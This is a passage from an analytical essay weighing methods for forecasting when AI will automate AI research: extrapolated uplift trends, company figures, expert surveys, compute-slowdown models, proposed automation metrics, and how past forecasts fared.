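| Extra research uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, adjusted to match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Nearly all of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so an error there would affect most of the dates.

Another problem with the February date is that it comes from a rare subset of simulations. The forecasters ran their model with its usual range of assumptions and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The probability of a speed-up that large was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model, made less than three months earlier.

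If the model's 4% was right, one noisy measurement shouldn't make a 1.7x speed-up certain. Suppose METR was five times as likely to report its result if the true speed-up was at least 1.7x than if it was smaller. That would raise the probability from 4% to only 17%. If 4% was obviously too low, the model was wrong about something important, and its forecast from the surviving histories deserves less trust too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but couldn't reach strong conclusions. When they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2x in May, the predicted dates moved later.

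Others who take these scenarios seriously are less confident about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year below 50%, though not far below. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and points out that small differences in acceleration can change the date dramatically. Cotra describes as naive her own extrapolation, in which compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

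### Extending companies' own figures

Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude leads seems to need less modelling, because the top of the scale is full automation. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who projected from this data that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

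The result depends heavily on which curve is used. If the share had kept multiplying as it did from March to August, it would have reached 100% in October 2026, when METR still found that AI mostly helped by assisting people. A straight line through the same two points reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped logistic curve passes 90% in January 2027 and then flattens. Anthropic's full graph has more data than these two points, but nobody has watched a company go through the last part of the curve. Since Claude can "lead" work under human supervision, even a 100% share wouldn't necessarily mean that people had stopped contributing.

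Fitting the same kind of S-curve to OpenAI's figures gives a later date. The curves for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, extrapolated from the March and October success rates, both reach 90% in early 2028. If those curves held, agents would still fail a tenth of these tasks several months after most of the AI Futures methods predict that agents will replace the researchers. The measured rates may understate agents' improvement, though, if staff delegate harder tasks over time.

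### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Bengio and colleagues drew on its work for the wide range of possibilities for 2030 that they published in February 2026. That was nine months before METR's assessment, so the range can't reflect how experts reacted to METR's findings.

Survey respondents can consider evidence that can't be plotted on a graph, such as whether a company's staff trust its agents. But they may mean different things by automation, and a median date doesn't show how they reasoned from today's systems to their dates. If half of them assume that compute will keep growing and half expect it to slow, the median forecast describes neither case. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking for separate forecasts, for instance one assuming that compute growth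 continues and another assuming that it halves after 2028.

### If compute stops growing

Every trend in this section comes from a period in which compute grew rapidly. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles every seven months (the match with the older doubling time for time horizons is a coincidence). On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add. Compute contributes log₁₀ 5, or 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. Efficiency doubles 12/7 times a year, so it contributes 12/7 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.52.

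| | From compute | From efficiency | Total per year | Share of former pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5x a year | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Compute stops, efficiency doubles every 7 months | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 42% |
| Compute stops, efficiency doubles every 13 months | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 23% |

If efficiency is unaffected, a year's worth of progress takes almost two and a half years. If efficiency slows to Forethought's fixed-compute rate of one doubling every 13 months, the same progress takes more than four years. To restore the old pace without more compute, efficiency would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast in the first case and 4.4 times as fast in the second.

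This calculation assumes that each order of magnitude of effective compute brings the same gain in capability, whether it comes from chips or algorithms. It also leaves out any speed-up from AI doing the research. The 42% estimate assumes either that researchers keep finding improvements at the old rate even though their experimental compute has stopped growing, or that only training compute stops growing. The 23% estimate is based on a history in which the Transformer provided most of the gain. With Gundlach's dates for the same history, efficiency doubles every 18 months and the estimate falls to about 17%.

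Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply similar reasoning to METR's trend. Let Y be the time horizon, A algorithmic efficiency, C training compute and E experimental compute. They assume that Y depends only on effective compute, A × C, and that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress that matters. After an adjustment period, this gives

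growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

As before, λ is the effect of extra research input and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. γ is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If C and E grow at the same rate, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth.

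This works only if γ is constant. The researchers tested that with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had divided its compute between model size and training text. They don't consider this decisive, since they tested only two families and the lines seemed to flatten somewhat at the upper end.

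They then took OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows around 2028. Under their model, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

The paper acknowledges that its central assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. An appendix lets both labour and compute contribute to research. Suppose labour has a weight of one-third, λ/β is 1, and labour and compute have been growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halves and labour growth stays the same, horizons grow at 58% of their former pace instead of 50%. To restore the former pace, labour would have to grow 3.5 times as fast as before. A company couldn't come close to that by hiring, but it might manage it with AI systems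 doing research.

Events since the paper came out are also hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. Horizons have grown faster than the paper's seven-month trend, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. A surge in experimental compute or a one-time gain from reasoning could explain the faster growth in a way that is consistent with the model. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they're right, a forecaster who extends the recent pace is assuming that those inputs will keep growing as quickly.

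Shifting compute from one use to another can also affect a trend. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute, the company can give it fifty times as much without buying more chips. Once it takes half, reallocation can at most double it. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the growth of time horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

A slowdown in compute growth in 2028 would come too late to matter much for forecasts that put automation in 2027. But if AI still can't do some necessary part of research by then, automation will be delayed into a period when compute may grow more slowly, which could turn a delay of months into one of years.

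### Trends that are easy to measure

Researchers at Epoch AI say these forecasts often suffer from "streetlighting", which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Training a small model like GPT-2 is easy to test because a program can score the result. Coordinating five projects with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success is closer to real research, but much harder to test.

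Greenblatt underestimated how much AI's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. He had expected the 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. He now thinks it is around 20 times as long, and that well over 100 times is plausible. A forecaster could therefore get very different starting points by choosing tasks that are scored differently. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, which a program can't easily score.

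Research taste is the hardest part to calibrate, because there are few reliable examples of good judgement. In the median history that Lifland and colleagues kept from their model, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Tests that could check this give conflicting results. The best model did better than the best human in TasteVal, but agents showed much weaker judgement in the shadow evaluations and failed to match a known advance in InnovationEval.

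A company could try to settle this by asking agents to choose among ideas it has already tested. But it has tested few of them at full scale, its researchers may credit the wrong ones, and it doesn't know how the ideas it rejected would have done. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend in research taste is therefore unsure of both the trend's starting point and what its units mean.

Forecasters also have to guess which missing skill will hold AI back longest. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI takes over 55 of 60 kinds of research task and does them instantly. Researchers would work 12 times as fast if all 60 kinds had taken equal time, but only twice as fast if the other five had taken half their time. Two forecasters could therefore agree about AI's progress and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

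### Better indicators

Epoch's researchers propose an inventory of the work done at a frontier AI company. It divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates from 0 to 5 how much current AI automates each task. American economists use a government database called O*NET to divide about 1,000 jobs into tasks, but its description of a computer scientist's work is too general for this purpose. Epoch's category for running experiments and models, for example, has separate parts for monitoring training runs, maintaining the hardware and keeping public services reliable. The researchers split up tasks that AI might automate at very different times, taking particular care with those that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training method.

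OpenAI's agents succeed at monitoring training runs 79% of the time but at launching them only 35% of the time, a difference that a broader category would hide. If outsiders had success rates for every task, they could see which parts of research a rising benchmark score covers.

The ratings are subjective, and Epoch's researchers don't know which tasks AI must automate to start an intelligence explosion. Some tasks may also become unnecessary. AI systems doing research might not need to write memos for each other, for instance, and could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. An average rating of 4 out of 5 could therefore mean that one essential task is still limiting progress or that the remaining tasks no longer matter.

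Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that cover companies' inputs and decisions as well as AI's abilities. Several would help with the problems above:

- The distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, would show how much companies rely on chips as AI takes over labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to separate spending on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers.
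- Records of how researchers spend their time would show which tasks people still have to do.
- The use of AI in high-stakes decisions would show whether companies trust its judgement when a mistake is expensive.
- Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI would avoid relying on their own estimates of uplift.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough. It would be worrying if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work, even if its benchmark scores were rising. They suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, and that outsiders could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources.

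To address the problem of hindsight, a company could also record which ideas its staff and agents favour before each experiment, try a few rejected ideas at larger scale, and compare the results years later. Testing the rejected ideas would use compute that could go to more promising ones, which may be why such records are scarce.

### The record of past forecasts

Over the last 18 months, most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Todd's own forecast from March 2025 was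 also too slow.

This is useful evidence against the idea that AI forecasts are mostly hype. But it covers one period in which progress sped up, and anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate in such a period. Forecasters used to elections and wars may also be poorly prepared for a technology that improves exponentially, because expecting little change works well for many political questions.

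Specialists also underestimated the acceleration. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project's mistake is more informative because the group published its revisions. In December 2025, it moved its forecast for automated coding three to five years later than in *AI 2027*, in significant part because it expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's findings contradict that expectation. By April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

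The December revision wasn't unreasonable. Second Thoughts cites an early *AI 2027* self-assessment that put AI uplift at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. It put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful within a year, or at least one of these measurements is badly wrong. In either case, an extrapolation of uplift from early 2026 would have failed.

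Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overstates the length of tasks AI can complete in real research by a factor of more than 100. If he and METR are both right, the scenario predicted autonomous work too early and slightly underestimated acceleration. This suggests that it was wrong about how much acceleration depends on autonomous work. If AI can speed up research while it can complete only short tasks, then a speedup is weaker evidence that AI is about to replace researchers.

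Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has not yet been resolved. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make the prediction precise enough to test and explained why he thought it unlikely. He gave the company credit for making a prediction but wished it had also made intermediate predictions. Without those, a forecaster can be badly wrong for years before anyone can tell.

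Frequent updates make errors visible sooner, but they can overreact to new evidence. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and METR's assessment was the biggest reason. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the published version of the assessment "is missing too much", and even Cotra, who finds it alarming, wants far more concrete evidence. A large revision may be the right response to a real acceleration. But if the redacted evidence showed that AI caused only half as much of the speed-up, the same methods would move the date later again.
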